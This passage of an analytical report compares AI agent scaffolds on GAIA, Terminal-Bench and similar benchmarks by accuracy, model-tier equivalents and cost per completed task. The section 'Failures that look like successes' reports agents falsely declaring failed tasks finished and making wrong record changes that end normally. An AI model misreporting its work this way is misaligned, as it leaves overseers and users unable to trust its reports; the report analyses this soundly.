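Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are the small, medium and large tiers of Anthropic's Claude models in this experiment. A scaffold's gain can be stated as a share of the gain from moving up one tier, as with a model-generation equivalent. In the table, the gain from moving up a tier is the difference between the two models when both use ReAct. For the figures in brackets, interrupted runs are counted as wrong.

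| Step | Level | Size of step in points | Smaller model's gain from its best scaffold | Gain in tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku to Sonnet | 1 | 20.1 | 2.4 (0) | 0.12 (0) |
| Haiku to Sonnet | 2 | 20.9 | 19.3 (11.2) | 0.92 (0.54) |
| Sonnet to Opus | 1 | 17.0 | 13.4 (6.9) | 0.79 (0.41) |
| Sonnet to Opus | 2 | 3.5 | 22.1 (9.7) | 6.3 (2.8) |

With a better scaffold, Haiku never quite reaches Sonnet's ReAct score, though it comes within 1.6 points at Level 2. Sonnet scores lower than Opus at Level 1 but much higher at Level 2 (74.4% against 55.8%).

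The figure of 6.3 tiers is so high mainly because Opus did unusually badly in ReAct at Level 2. It scored only 3.5 points above Sonnet, and each score has a margin of error of at least 8 points. When both models use planner-actor-rater, the step from Sonnet to Opus is 9.3 points, and Sonnet's gain shrinks to 2.4 tiers. The size of a tier therefore depends on the scaffold used to measure it, as does the size of METR's "GPT".

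Tiers also leave out price. In ReAct, Opus is cheaper per correct answer than Sonnet at both levels, even though its tokens cost more. Sonnet used 718,000 tokens per Level 2 question, more than twice as many as Opus, and still got fewer answers right. On Level 2, switching from Sonnet to Opus in ReAct adds 3.5 points and cuts the cost of a correct answer by 31%. Keeping Sonnet and switching to planner-then-executor adds 22 points but raises the cost by 18%. The scaffold change is worth about six times as much as the model upgrade by accuracy, but it is worse than no change by cost per correct answer. Making both changes gives 82.4% accuracy at $0.59 per correct answer, which beats either change alone.

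The planner-actor-rater scaffold is easier to justify with Haiku. With it, Haiku scores almost as well at Level 2 as Sonnet does with ReAct, and costs about a third less per correct answer.

### Different tools, and reasoning that may have stayed on

Starace ran ReAct unmodified, with its default tools, which Inspect Evals' *GAIA* lists as Bash, Python and web browsing. The planning scaffolds had a web search tool instead of the browser, plus a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore measures the combined effect of the tools and the scaffold's structure.

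This matters a great deal for the 28-point gap between ReAct and planner-actor-rater. Opus gained almost as much from planner-then-executor, which has no rater and no second attempt. Both planner scaffolds use a written plan and the same tools, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the tools. ReAct also averaged 22 actions per Level 2 question, compared with 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. Starace treats this as a difference in how the scaffolds behave, but a browser may need more steps than a search tool to find the same page. Running ReAct with the search tool would show how much of the gain comes from the scaffold.

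The two planning scaffolds had the same tools, so comparing them is a fairer test of structure. Haiku scored about 25 points higher on both levels with a rater, while Gemini scored 11 points lower on Level 2 with one. The other differences are small enough to be chance. Similarly, in HAL's GAIA results, the same change of scaffold helped some models and hurt others.

A second problem is that Gemini probably kept reasoning, even though Starace switched reasoning off in the configuration for every run. According to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons at the "high" level by default and doesn't support even the "minimal" one. The November 2026 version of *Reasoning*, part of UK AISI's documentation for the testing software, states that trying to switch reasoning off for a Gemini Pro model leaves it on and logs a warning. Gemini's logs also contain 4,000 to 7,000 tokens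 per attempt that fit none of the usual categories. Starace attributes them to Google's search tool, but they could be reasoning.

GPT-5.5 can run with reasoning off, but if a tester leaves the setting blank, it reasons at "medium", the default listed in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*. Whether it reasoned in this experiment depends on how Starace configured it.

Comparisons between scaffolds on one model should still hold despite the difference in reasoning settings, because each model had the same setting in all three scaffolds. Comparisons between models are less reliable. Gemini's lead at Level 2 may come partly from reasoning, which the Claude models ran without. This difference could also explain why planner-actor-rater clearly beat ReAct only for Claude, since a model that already plans in its own reasoning may benefit less from a separate planner. However, Gemini gained 17 points from planner-then-executor,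 which counts against that explanation.

Starace also calculated the costs, multiplying logged token counts by list prices and applying the discounts for cached text that HAL mostly ignores, but didn't check the totals against the bills. For GPT-5.5 in planner-then-executor, the average token counts at OpenAI's prices come to $0.237 per Level 2 question, which matches Starace's total. That total therefore includes no search fees, although OpenAI charges per call for search and some other tools. ReAct had its own browser and probably avoided such fees, so the planning scaffolds may look somewhat cheaper than they were.

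GAIA's questions and answers for these levels are also public, so models may have seen some of them in training. Memorised answers would make every system look more accurate, and cheaper per correct answer, than it would be on new questions. Starace points out that accuracy at Level 1 still varied with the scaffold, which pure memorisation wouldn't explain, although partial memorisation remains possible.

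### The predictions that failed

Starace registered four predictions about accuracy, and one held without qualification. It was that at least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more at Level 1, which Haiku did easily. This prediction was undemanding because any one of five models could satisfy it.

Starace also expected more capable models to depend less on their scaffold. Without the interrupted runs, the Level 1 gap shrinks from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 the gaps are 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest Claude model, had the largest. With all runs included, the prediction doesn't hold at either level. Opus's gap may be larger at Level 2 because a poor scaffold holds a strong model back more on hard tasks, or smaller at Level 1 because Opus had little room to improve there, where it scored 83% in ReAct. Starace's data aren't enough to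 tell which explanation is right, and the difference in tools could also explain the Level 2 gap.

The third prediction was that planner-actor-rater would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1. At Level 2, it beat ReAct by 19 to 28 points with Claude, excluding interrupted runs, but the gains of 5.8 points with Gemini and 1.6 with GPT-5.5 could both be due to chance. Contrary to the prediction, Sonnet also gained 13 points at Level 1, though this gain is significant only when interrupted runs are excluded.

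Starace suggests that a rater may catch mistakes that ReAct would miss. At Level 2, averaged over the models, agents that hit a tool error still reached the right answer 57% of the time with planner-actor-rater and 38% with ReAct. The 57% is fragile because Haiku's 100% rate comes from a single error and Gemini had no errors. For Opus, the rate was 29% with both scaffolds, despite its large gain in accuracy.

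The last prediction failed. Starace expected planner-then-executor to have a particular advantage on questions that come with a document to read. With all runs included, one of the ten combinations of model and level supported this and four contradicted it. Without the interrupted runs, none supported it. The test was weak evidence either way, because only 16 of the 139 questions had such a document. Gemini and GPT-5.5 had already answered all the Level 2 document questions correctly in ReAct, so no plan could have improved their scores on those questions.

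## Coding scaffolds with similar pass rates, measured by cost per completed task

Replacing the scaffold often changed how many questions a model answered correctly on GAIA, but popular coding scaffolds usually differ much less in pass rate. Several studies from 2026 ran the same model in two or more coding scaffolds and found similar pass rates, but costs that typically differed by a factor of up to five. One study found a 40-fold difference in tokens. These scaffolds would look about equal in percentage points or log-odds, so the choice between them depends mostly on cost per completed task.

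### Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK

The factor of 40 comes from Vats and Golev, who ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. The benchmark consists of command-line work, such as compiling a large program, repairing a broken installation or training a fraud-detection model, and automatic tests check the results.

Goose puts a list of the project's files in the prompt at the start. OpenCode loads nothing in advance and works in a loop of tool calls. OpenHands-SDK can delegate work to subagents, retry failed steps and verify its own results. All three had nearly the same system prompt and a limit of 15 minutes per task. Goose and OpenHands-SDK were also limited to 40 turns, but OpenCode was not.

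The token figures include failed runs. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Scaffold | Model | Pass rate | Tokens per solved task | Average turns | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | Qwen | 48% | 28,142 | 18.0 | about 750 |
| OpenHands-SDK | Qwen | 50% | 841,201 | 26.0 | about 16,200 |
| OpenCode | Qwen | 50% | 1,147,740 | 21.7 | about 26,400 |
| Goose | MiniMax | 38% | 36,950 | 25.3 | about 560 |
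| OpenHands-SDK | MiniMax | 46% | 843,286 | 24.2 | about 16,000 |
| OpenCode | MiniMax | 46% | 1,546,977 | 27.5 | about 25,900 |

The largest difference in pass rate is 8 points, between Goose and the other two scaffolds on MiniMax. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between Goose and OpenCode is 0 to 18 points.

Nearly all of the token gap between OpenCode and Goose comes from tokens per turn, since OpenCode took at most 1.2 times as many turns. Vats and Golev connect the gap with idle turns, in which the agent neither changes a file nor issues a new command. OpenCode averaged about two of these per task and Goose 0.2 to 0.3, but two idle turns out of 22 or more account for only about a tenth of OpenCode's tokens.

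Goose's figure of 750 tokens per turn is hard to believe. An agent normally sends the model its instructions and the whole conversation at every turn, and the shared instructions included four written skill guides, which alone probably take up more than 750 tokens. Goose doesn't break down its total, which may leave out most of the text that was sent repeatedly. If the total counts each part of the conversation only once, and the conversation grew evenly, Goose processed about 128,000 tokens per Qwen run instead of 13,500. OpenCode's disadvantage would then be a factor of about 4.

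Vats and Golev list token accounting among the likely causes. They argue that the ratio of 40 is robust because it uses totals, but using totals doesn't help if the totals count different things. Vats and Golev also treat 40 times the tokens as about 40 times the spending, although the totals for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK include cached tokens, which providers usually sell at a discount.

The comparison between OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK is more reliable because the study counted their tokens in the same way. The two had equal pass rates on both models, but OpenCode used 36% more tokens per solved task with Qwen and 83% more with MiniMax. The confidence intervals still overlap.

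### HarnessTax and similar comparisons

A study that used the same price list for every run found a much smaller range. *HarnessTax* (2026), by Melissa Pan, Shuo Yang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and the evaluation company Arena, tested seven models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi, a minimal open-source scaffold. The researchers drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Lite (small bug fixes) and Terminal-Bench 2.0. They ran every combination of model and scaffold three times on each task and priced all tokens at the list prices of 1 September 2026.

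In *The Harness Margin Opportunity*, the investor Tunguz (2026) reports that the most expensive scaffold cost 1.1 to 5.1 times as much per attempt as the cheapest on SWE-bench Lite, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, cost 71% less in Pi than in Claude Code. None of the 42 quality comparisons showed a significant difference.

With only 30 tasks per benchmark, a scaffold could be several points better without the difference being statistically significant. Some of the tasks were also too easy to separate the scaffolds. *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness* (Fuentes Leone, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 passed about 97% in all three, which left almost no room to detect any difference between them.

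*What Does a Harness Buy?* accounted for chance more directly by rerunning the same scaffold. It tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and found that switching scaffolds changed about as many individual results as a repeat run did. Where the data were good enough to set a limit, two scaffolds differed by at most 2 to 5 points. But OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points on one model and led by 14 on another. Cost differences also varied by model, from under 10% to a factor of 3 or 4.

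Other tests give similar ranges. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the research institute imec, reports that a resolved task cost $0.35 to $0.70, depending on the model and scaffold. Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1* reports 27,280 runs of the company's own November 2026 benchmark, covering 22 scaffolds and five models. With the model fixed, the most expensive scaffold cost 1.8 to 5.0 times as much per task as the cheapest, and each model had a different best-value scaffold.

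Costs can be harder to measure than pass rates. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's own agent software with a neutral scaffold, deepagents, on 80 private tasks. Pass rates differed by 1.25 points in each comparison. On Claude Opus 4.8, deepagents cost an estimated 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task. But 58 runs on the Anthropic account left no usage record, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which scaffold made those runs. An earlier version of the paper reported wrong costs because its software misread the usage data.

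### Where the extra tokens come from

Some of the cost is fixed overhead. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) measured the text that each scaffold sends before any work begins. Claude Code's system prompt and the descriptions of its 18 tools come to 12,800 tokens, and Codex's come to 11,400. A bare scaffold whose only tool runs Bash commands sends 240 tokens. Over a run of 30 model calls, this adds up to 384,000 tokens for Claude Code and about 7,000 for the bare scaffold.

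Tool results can add far more. *kw-bench* (2026) ran four scaffolds on practical office-style work with a model made by neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. OpenCode returned 291,000 characters of tool output to the model, Codex 3.75 million and Claude Code 6.78 million. Claude Code read PDFs as page images, which stayed in the conversation, so every later call included them. It averaged 458,000 input tokens per call over 358 calls. Reading pages as images may be an advantage with Claude, which handles them well, but it was expensive with this model.

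Ordinary faults also waste tokens. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) ran the model Kimi-K3 in five scaffolds and found that several of them started coding tasks in the wrong Python environment, so the agent hit import errors and retried repeatedly. Another kind of waste appeared at almost the same rate in all five, so it probably comes from the model or the tasks, and changing the scaffold would not remove it.

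### Caching, prices and repeated runs

A scaffold that sends a lot of text can still be cheap if the provider charges the cached price for most of it. Suppose new tokens cost $1.00 per million and cached ones $0.10. A scaffold that sends a million tokens, 90% of them cached, costs $0.19, while one that sends 400,000 new tokens costs $0.40. Without the discount, the first would cost more, at $1.00.

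If a provider cuts all of a model's token prices by the same percentage, the cost of every scaffold falls by that percentage and their order stays the same, but a change in the price of cached tokens alone can reverse the order. A frozen price list, like the one in *HarnessTax*, makes scaffolds comparable, but the dollar figures go out of date when the provider changes its prices.

Caching can also fail without any change in the scaffold. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the same job with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.08 in Pi and $1.86 in Claude Code at list prices. The service supplied 92% to 98% of Pi's input from its cache, but 2% to 11% of Claude Code's. Claude Code's caching worked normally through the same service with two other models. The 23-fold difference therefore applies to that combination of scaffold, service and model, not to Claude Code in general.

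In *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026), by contrast, Codex cost about six times as much as Claude Code when both ran Claude Opus 4.8. More than 90% of Claude Code's recorded tokens with Claude models were cache reads, compared with none for Codex. With a GPT model, Codex cost only 1.0 to 1.4 times as much. These costs are the scaffolds' own estimates, which nobody had checked against the bills.

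Costs also vary by chance. *Identical Runs, Different Results* ran 25 pairings of agent and model three times each, and in the median case the most expensive run cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest. A single run of each scaffold on the same job therefore can't reliably show that one scaffold is twice as expensive as the other.

The same problem affects tests of smaller changes. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) tested three cost-saving strategies in Claude Code, running each strategy once on ten tasks from each of six code repositories. One strategy, RepoMap, raised the cost by 31% on scikit-learn and lowered it by 20% on xarray. On SymPy, RepoMap raised the cost by 10% and Claude Code solved eight tasks instead of ten, so each solved task cost 37% more. On Sphinx, RepoMap cut the cost by 7.5% and Claude Code solved eight tasks instead of six, so each solved task cost 31% less. Some of this variation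 may reflect real differences between repositories, but ten tasks per repository are too few to tell.

### Scaffolds that cost more and complete more

Coding scaffolds often have similar pass rates, but not always. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) ran GPT-5 twice through a set of hacking challenges in each of three scaffolds, and Codex solved significantly more than the other two. The costs per solve are calculated from both runs combined.

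| Scaffold | Solved in each pass | Solved at least once | Solved both times | Cost per pass | Cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70, 70 | 81 | 59 | $27.71 | $0.40 |
| OpenCode | 57, 54 | 67 | 44 | $11.93 | $0.21 |
| Pi | 58, 46 | 65 | 39 | $12.00 | $0.23 |

Codex clearly scored the highest, but it also cost the most per solve. OpenCode and Pi were cheaper partly because they gave up earlier on many challenges, which also left them fewer chances to recover from a wrong start. Each additional solve from using Codex instead of OpenCode cost about $1.09.

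Running the cheaper system again is a strong alternative, as it was with the simple retries on HumanEval. Two passes of OpenCode solved 67 challenges for $23.86, and one pass of Codex solved 70 for $27.71. If the buyer can recognise a success and retry only the failures, OpenCode gets cheaper still. However, two passes of Codex solved 14 challenges that two passes of OpenCode did not, and a security team may care more about those than about the average price.

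In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) found the same trade-off on 400 visual puzzles. They built two scaffolds for the open model DeepSeek V3.2. The simpler one looks for patterns and then writes a program to apply them. It solved 57.5% of the puzzles at $0.25 per attempted puzzle, or $0.43 per solved puzzle. The other can go back and look for new patterns when its program fails. It solved 67.25% at $0.62 per attempted puzzle, or $0.92 per solved puzzle. The simpler scaffold's solve rate was 9.75 percentage points lower, but it cost less than half as much per solved puzzle.

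Outside coding, a poor match between model and scaffold can lower scores so much that the cost comparison hardly matters. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) uses "harness tax" to mean lost points, rather than extra cost as in *HarnessTax*. On its 55 computer-use tasks, the average score of Qwen3.8 Flash Next fell from 81.64 to 28.90 when only the required format for its clicks and keystrokes changed. In one task, the model failed three times because it put each screen coordinate in square brackets.

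### Cost-of-pass and the expert's fee

Cost per completed task ranks the available systems but doesn't show whether any of them is worth using. Erol and colleagues' cost-of-pass framework therefore also compares them with a human expert. For each problem, the frontier is the lowest c/p (cost per attempt divided by pass rate) of any available model, or the expert's fee if that is lower. A new model or technique has economic value if it lowers this frontier.

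An enhancement can improve one model without moving the frontier, because another system may already be cheaper. It can also be valuable on a weak model but worthless on a strong one. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026) describes a test by the software developer Naresh Jain, who had agents build the same web service ten times under each condition. Jain's scaffold supplied detailed specifications and had the agent check its work against them. He used a separate set of 178 tests to determine whether each attempt passed.

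GPT-6 Sol passed all ten times with or without the scaffold, but the scaffold raised its cost per attempt from about $0.41 to $2.68. A cheaper model passed three times without the scaffold and ten times with it, and each accepted run with the scaffold cost less than an attempt by GPT-6 Sol alone. The scaffold therefore reduced the lowest cost per completed task, but only when used with the cheaper model.

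Ten runs of one task are a small test, and the costs exclude the work of writing the specifications. If that work took $500 of an engineer's time, it would take more than 1,200 runs to recover the expense at a saving of at most $0.41 per run.

Some companies may come to include such measures in their accounting. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) proposes cost-of-pass as one of five measures for firms that buy AI from several providers, and gives an example in which the model that costs least per attempt costs most per success.

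### When checking costs more than the agent

If checking an attempt costs v, the cost per completed task becomes (c + v)/p, as in the earlier example with a $2.00 reviewer. As v grows, c matters less, and eventually the system with the highest success rate is the cheapest.

Vats and Golev's results for MiniMax show how large the difference can be. The table assumes that tokens cost an average of $0.30 per million, checking each attempt takes $5 worth of a developer's time, and the developer would charge $50 to do a task from scratch.

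| | Goose | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 38% | 46% |
| Tokens per attempt | 14,000 | 712,000 |
| Cost per attempt, c | $0.004 | $0.213 |
| Cost per completed task, c/p | $0.01 | $0.46 |
| With checking, (c + v)/p | $13.17 | $11.33 |
| Saving per task compared with the developer alone | $14.00 | $17.79 |

OpenCode costs about 40 times as much per completed task as Goose when the cost of checking is left out, but 14% less when it is included. OpenCode becomes cheaper once checking costs more than about $0.99 per attempt, which is about one minute of work at $60 an hour. Goose's doubtful token count hardly affects this result, because even ten times as many tokens would cost only four cents.

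The last row assumes that the firm tries the agent once and gives the failed tasks to the developer, so the saving is p × $50 − c − v. Switching from OpenCode to Goose would save 21 cents of tokens per task but lose $4 of completed work. Even if checking were free, OpenCode would be better whenever a completed task is worth more than about $2.62.

These conclusions assume that the 8-point difference is real. If the two scaffolds are equally good, Goose is cheaper by only 21 cents per attempt, no matter how much checking costs. OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode had equal pass rates, so the cheaper one is the better buy on these figures.

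Spending less on tokens also doesn't create anything for the customer. Tunguz imagines two start-ups with the same $250,000 contract, one earning a gross margin of 38% and the other 75% because of what each built around the model. The second keeps an extra $92,500 as long as the price doesn't fall. If competitors adopt equally cheap scaffolds, much of that money may go to customers through lower prices.

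### Failures that look like successes

A reviewer doesn't have to read an attempt that the agent itself reports as failed. If the agent presents a share s of its attempts as finished, the cost per completed task is (c + sv)/p. If it correctly reports every failure, s equals p and the cost is c/p + v. Checking then adds v to the cost for every such system, so it can't change their order.

In the Terminal-Bench Pro study, OpenHands-SDK with Qwen solved 25 tasks and wrongly declared six others finished. The other 19 runs failed visibly, for example by reaching the turn limit. If reviewing one run costs v, reviewing only the 31 declared solutions would cost 1.24v per success, compared with 2v for reviewing all 50 runs.

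The evidence is weak for Vats and Golev's conclusion that users can trust OpenCode when it reports success. They recorded no false declarations for Goose or OpenCode, but their method counts one only if the agent called a finish command, so a scaffold that stops without calling one could never produce a false declaration. In 15 of OpenCode's failed runs with Qwen, the agent stopped voluntarily. If a user took those runs for finished work, they would have to review 40 attempts to find 25 successes.

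Undetected failures are more serious when the agent changes something that matters. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a test environment for business tasks such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. An attempt passes only if it leaves the company's records in the right state and changes nothing else. Many failed attempts made valid changes and ended normally, so neither the agent's final message nor a list of successful tool calls would have revealed the failure.

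In such work, c/p understates the cost per completed task even if someone detects every failure, because it counts only the cost c of a failed attempt and not the cost of undoing what the attempt changed. Thinkingbox restores the original records before each attempt, but a real company would have to find and reverse a wrong refund before trying again.

### What counts as completed

Li, Ko and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks, so a model's average success rate can be compared with the share of tasks it completed in all 20 runs. The last column shows how much the cost per completed task rises if only those tasks count as completed.

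| Model | Average success rate | Completed in all 20 attempts | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 1.4 times |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 3.3 times |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 4.7 times |

The ranking by cost can therefore depend on how a completed task is defined. By the usual definition, Kimi-K3 is cheaper than Opus 5 if an attempt costs less than 86% as much. If a task counts as completed only when it succeeds all 20 times, Kimi-K3 is cheaper only if an attempt costs less than 37% as much. Between 37% and 86%, Opus 5 is cheaper only by the stricter definition.

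Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts. That would be useful to a programmer who can run tests to find a solution that works, but it's little use to a customer whose refund the agent handles only once.

Time limits also make it unclear which runs count as completed. Arjmandi found that 22 of 81 runs cancelled at the time limit had already produced a correct solution. In their breakdown of how runs ended, Vats and Golev count six of their 139 solved tasks as time-outs or other failures, presumably because they check for errors before test results. Whether such runs should count depends on whether the user would keep the work.

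### Tasks that no scaffold completes

None of the three scaffolds in the Terminal-Bench Pro study completed either of the two system-configuration tasks with either model. The tokens used in those 12 attempts still count toward total cost, which slightly raises the cost per completed task. Removing the two tasks would lower that figure for every scaffold, especially those that run for a long time before stopping without a solution.

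An agent that gives up early saves money on impossible tasks but fails some difficult ones it could have finished. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (Li, Gunawardena and Li, 2026) describes this trade-off for agents that run on a company's own equipment. A larger token budget raises the success rate but also the energy used by every failed run.

In Erol and colleagues' framework, the frontier cost of an unsolved task is the expert's fee. Suppose a change to OpenHands-SDK let Qwen complete the two configuration tasks as well as its original 25, but used 10% more tokens throughout. The cost per completed task would rise by about 2%. At $0.30 per million tokens, the extra tokens for all 50 tasks would cost about 63 cents, but if an expert charged $200 for each of the two tasks, the firm would save $400 in fees.

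## How the measures rank the same enhancements

The table below lists enhancements from all seven cases. "Unmeasured" means the experiment produced no figure for that measure. Gains in log-odds are in brackets after gains in points. The GAIA rows exclude the interrupted runs.

| Enhancement | Baseline and tasks | Compute multiplier | Points (log-odds) | Model generations | Time-horizon multiplier | Cost per completed task |
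|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LATS on GPT-3.5, first results | Chain of thought, HumanEval | above 10 | 36.9 (1.77) | 1.1 | unmeasured | unmeasured |
| LATS on GPT-3.5, re-run | Plain model, HumanEval | about 1.6 | 6.5 (0.37) | 0.4 | unmeasured | about 175 times |
| LATS on GPT-4, re-run | Plain model, HumanEval | no gain | −1.6 (−0.16) | unmeasured | unmeasured | about 70 times |
| OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 | Raw model, METR's 2024 tasks | unmeasured | 26 (2.10) | about 1.0 | unmeasured | unmeasured |
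| METR's fullest scaffold for GPT-4 | Basic scaffold, METR's 2024 tasks | unmeasured | 8 (0.36) | about 0.3 | unmeasured | unmeasured |
| Reinforcement learning and related changes in o3 | GPT-4o, capability index | unmeasured | 22 index points | 2.2 pretraining steps | unmeasured | unmeasured |
| Claude Code for Opus 4.5 | ReAct, METR's 2026 tasks | unmeasured | unmeasured | unmeasured | about 1.0 | unmeasured |
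| Codex for GPT-5 | Triframe, METR's 2026 tasks | unmeasured | unmeasured | unmeasured | below 1, not significant | unmeasured |
| Claude Code for Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent, CORE-Bench Hard | unmeasured | 35.6 (1.57) | 1.0 or −4.0 | unmeasured | −72% |
| Claude Code for Opus 4.1 | CORE-Agent, CORE-Bench Hard | unmeasured | −8.9 (−0.36) | −0.25 or 1.0 | unmeasured | −3% |
| Planner-actor-rater for Opus 4.7 | ReAct, GAIA Level 2 | unmeasured | 27.9 (1.40) | unmeasured | unmeasured | +33% |
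| Planner-actor-rater for Sonnet 4.6 | ReAct, GAIA Level 2 | unmeasured | 22.1 (0.97) | 6.3 tiers | unmeasured | +18% |
| Planner-then-executor for Gemini 3.1 Pro | ReAct, GAIA Level 2 | unmeasured | 16.7 (1.00) | unmeasured | unmeasured | −53% |
| OpenCode for MiniMax M2.5 | Goose, Terminal-Bench Pro | unmeasured | 8 (0.33) | unmeasured | unmeasured | about 40 times the tokens |

No row is complete. The two rows with a time horizon have no other figure, and only LATS has a compute multiplier. The 1.6 in the second row comes from an older version of GPT-3.5 than the row's other figures. The factor of 40 in the last row may be closer to 4, because Goose's token count is doubtful.

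Ranking the rows by any one column is meaningful only among rows that share tasks and a baseline, such as the three GAIA rows. LATS on HumanEval and Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard each added about 36 points, but a point on one benchmark isn't worth a fixed number of points on the other.

The generations column can also be misleading when the step between models is negative. With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 scores lower than Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 also scores lower with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, and dividing that loss by the negative step makes it look like a full generation of progress.

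### When the order can change

Suppose a tester tries two enhancements on the same model, with the same tasks and grader. Both start from the same baseline score p, so the one with the higher final score p′ gains more points. It also gains more in log-odds, because log-odds always rise with the success rate. It ranks higher in model generations if the successor model beats the baseline, and in compute if more training raises the score. The time horizon gives the same order if the slope of the fitted curve is fixed, because the horizon then depends only on the overall success rate.

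Cost per completed task is the exception because it uses information that the success rates don't contain. Kapoor and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval show a complete reversal. LATS came first in accuracy, the debugging agent LDB second and the plain model last, while the order by cost per solved problem was exactly the opposite. (The 0.2-point gap between LATS and LDB is well within the noise.)

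LATS was a bad buy even for someone who cared mainly about accuracy, because each extra success cost much more than it did with GPT-4. Adding LATS to GPT-3.5 solved about 11 more problems for an extra $9.44, or 89 cents each. Switching to plain GPT-4 instead solved about 26 more for an extra $1.88, or 7 cents each.

Whether cost reverses a ranking also depends on which costs the tester includes. With MiniMax, OpenCode has a higher pass rate than Goose but does much worse on token use. OpenCode comes out ahead again if the developer time spent checking each attempt costs more than about a dollar.

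Any other reversal needs a difference in the starting scores, the tasks or the definition of success.

### Claude Code on two sets of tasks

Opus 4.5 did much better with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent on CORE-Bench Hard, but not clearly better with Claude Code than with ReAct on METR's tasks. Neither team ran all three scaffolds on one set of tasks.

Still, the results are probably too far apart for noise alone to explain. With a slope of 0.6, a gain of 1.57 in log-odds corresponds to a sixfold longer time horizon, and METR's data make even a fivefold gain unlikely. If METR's 95% interval extends by a factor of 2 each way, the two estimates are nearly three standard errors apart. The slope comes from METR's tasks, though, and may not suit CORE-Bench Hard. Opus 4.5 also had the largest gain of the four models on CORE-Bench Hard, where the average was 17 points, and the largest of several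 noisy results is usually too high.

Claude Code's interactive design can't explain much of the difference either. The agent worked alone in both tests, so a scaffold built for conversation should have been at a disadvantage in both. The disadvantage might have been smaller on CORE-Bench Hard, where a fixed list of questions makes it clear when the task is finished.

The quality of the baseline is a more likely explanation. METR says it tries each new model on a small development set, picks a suitable scaffold and fixes spurious failures before the main test, so its baselines already include some of the gain that a better scaffold could bring. CORE-Agent, by contrast, seems to have suited Opus 4.5 badly, since the older Opus 4.1 scored higher with it.

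The mix of tasks could also matter. Reproducing a paper involves a lot of installing and repairing other people's software, which Claude Code may be especially good at. METR's tasks are more varied and mostly self-contained.

Running Opus 4.5 in ReAct on CORE-Bench Hard would help explain the gap between its scores with Claude Code and CORE-Agent. A score near Claude Code's would suggest that CORE-Agent is a weak baseline, and a score near CORE-Agent's would suggest that the gap comes from the tasks. For now, the odd result for Opus 4.1 makes a weak baseline the more likely explanation.

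### Scales, averages and definitions of success

Points and log-odds can rank two enhancements differently when the enhancements start from different scores. For small gains, the gain in log-odds is roughly the gain in success rate divided by p(1 − p), where p is the starting success rate.

Gemini started from a higher score than Sonnet on GAIA, so its gain is smaller in points but 0.03 larger in log-odds. That difference is much smaller than the margin of error, so the two gains are best treated as equal in log-odds.

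Averaging over many benchmarks can also reverse the order of two enhancements. The search tool in the earlier example added 23 points on one benchmark out of ten, which raised the capability index by about 0.9. A general improvement that added 3 points on every benchmark would raise the index by 1.2, so the search tool would rank far higher on web research but lower on the index. None of the scaffolds in the table has an index score, so nobody knows how much their gains would shrink in an average. Claude Code's gain on CORE-Bench Hard would raise the index by about 16 points if that were the only benchmark, and by perhaps a tenth as much if it were one of ten.

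The definition of success caused the clearest reversal in Starace's data. For Opus at Level 1, planner-then-executor is the worst scaffold if interrupted runs count as failures and the best if they are excluded. The reliability required for a time horizon can also reverse a result. In a hypothetical case from METR, removing careless errors shortens the 50% horizon but lengthens the 80% one.

How the work is graded also matters. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. A scaffold that had the agent tidy its code and write documentation might not improve its score on automatic checks but improve it a lot with a human reviewer. The table can't show this difference because its rows use automatic grading.

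### Converting gains into months

Since the columns have no common unit, it is tempting to convert them all into time. An enhancement worth six months would give a buyer today what the frontier would otherwise deliver in half a year. For a quantity that grows by a factor of R each year, a gain by a factor of g is worth

12 × log g / log R

months. For the capability index, the figure is 12 times the gain in points divided by the number of points gained per year.

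The conversion needs a rate for each measure:

- Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year.
- Gundlach and colleagues put the fall in the price of a fixed level of performance at about tenfold a year.
- Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses a growth rate of about 15-fold a year for effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation.
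- On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's best model rose from 126.6 in February 2024 to 146.4 in September 2025, or about 12.5 points a year.

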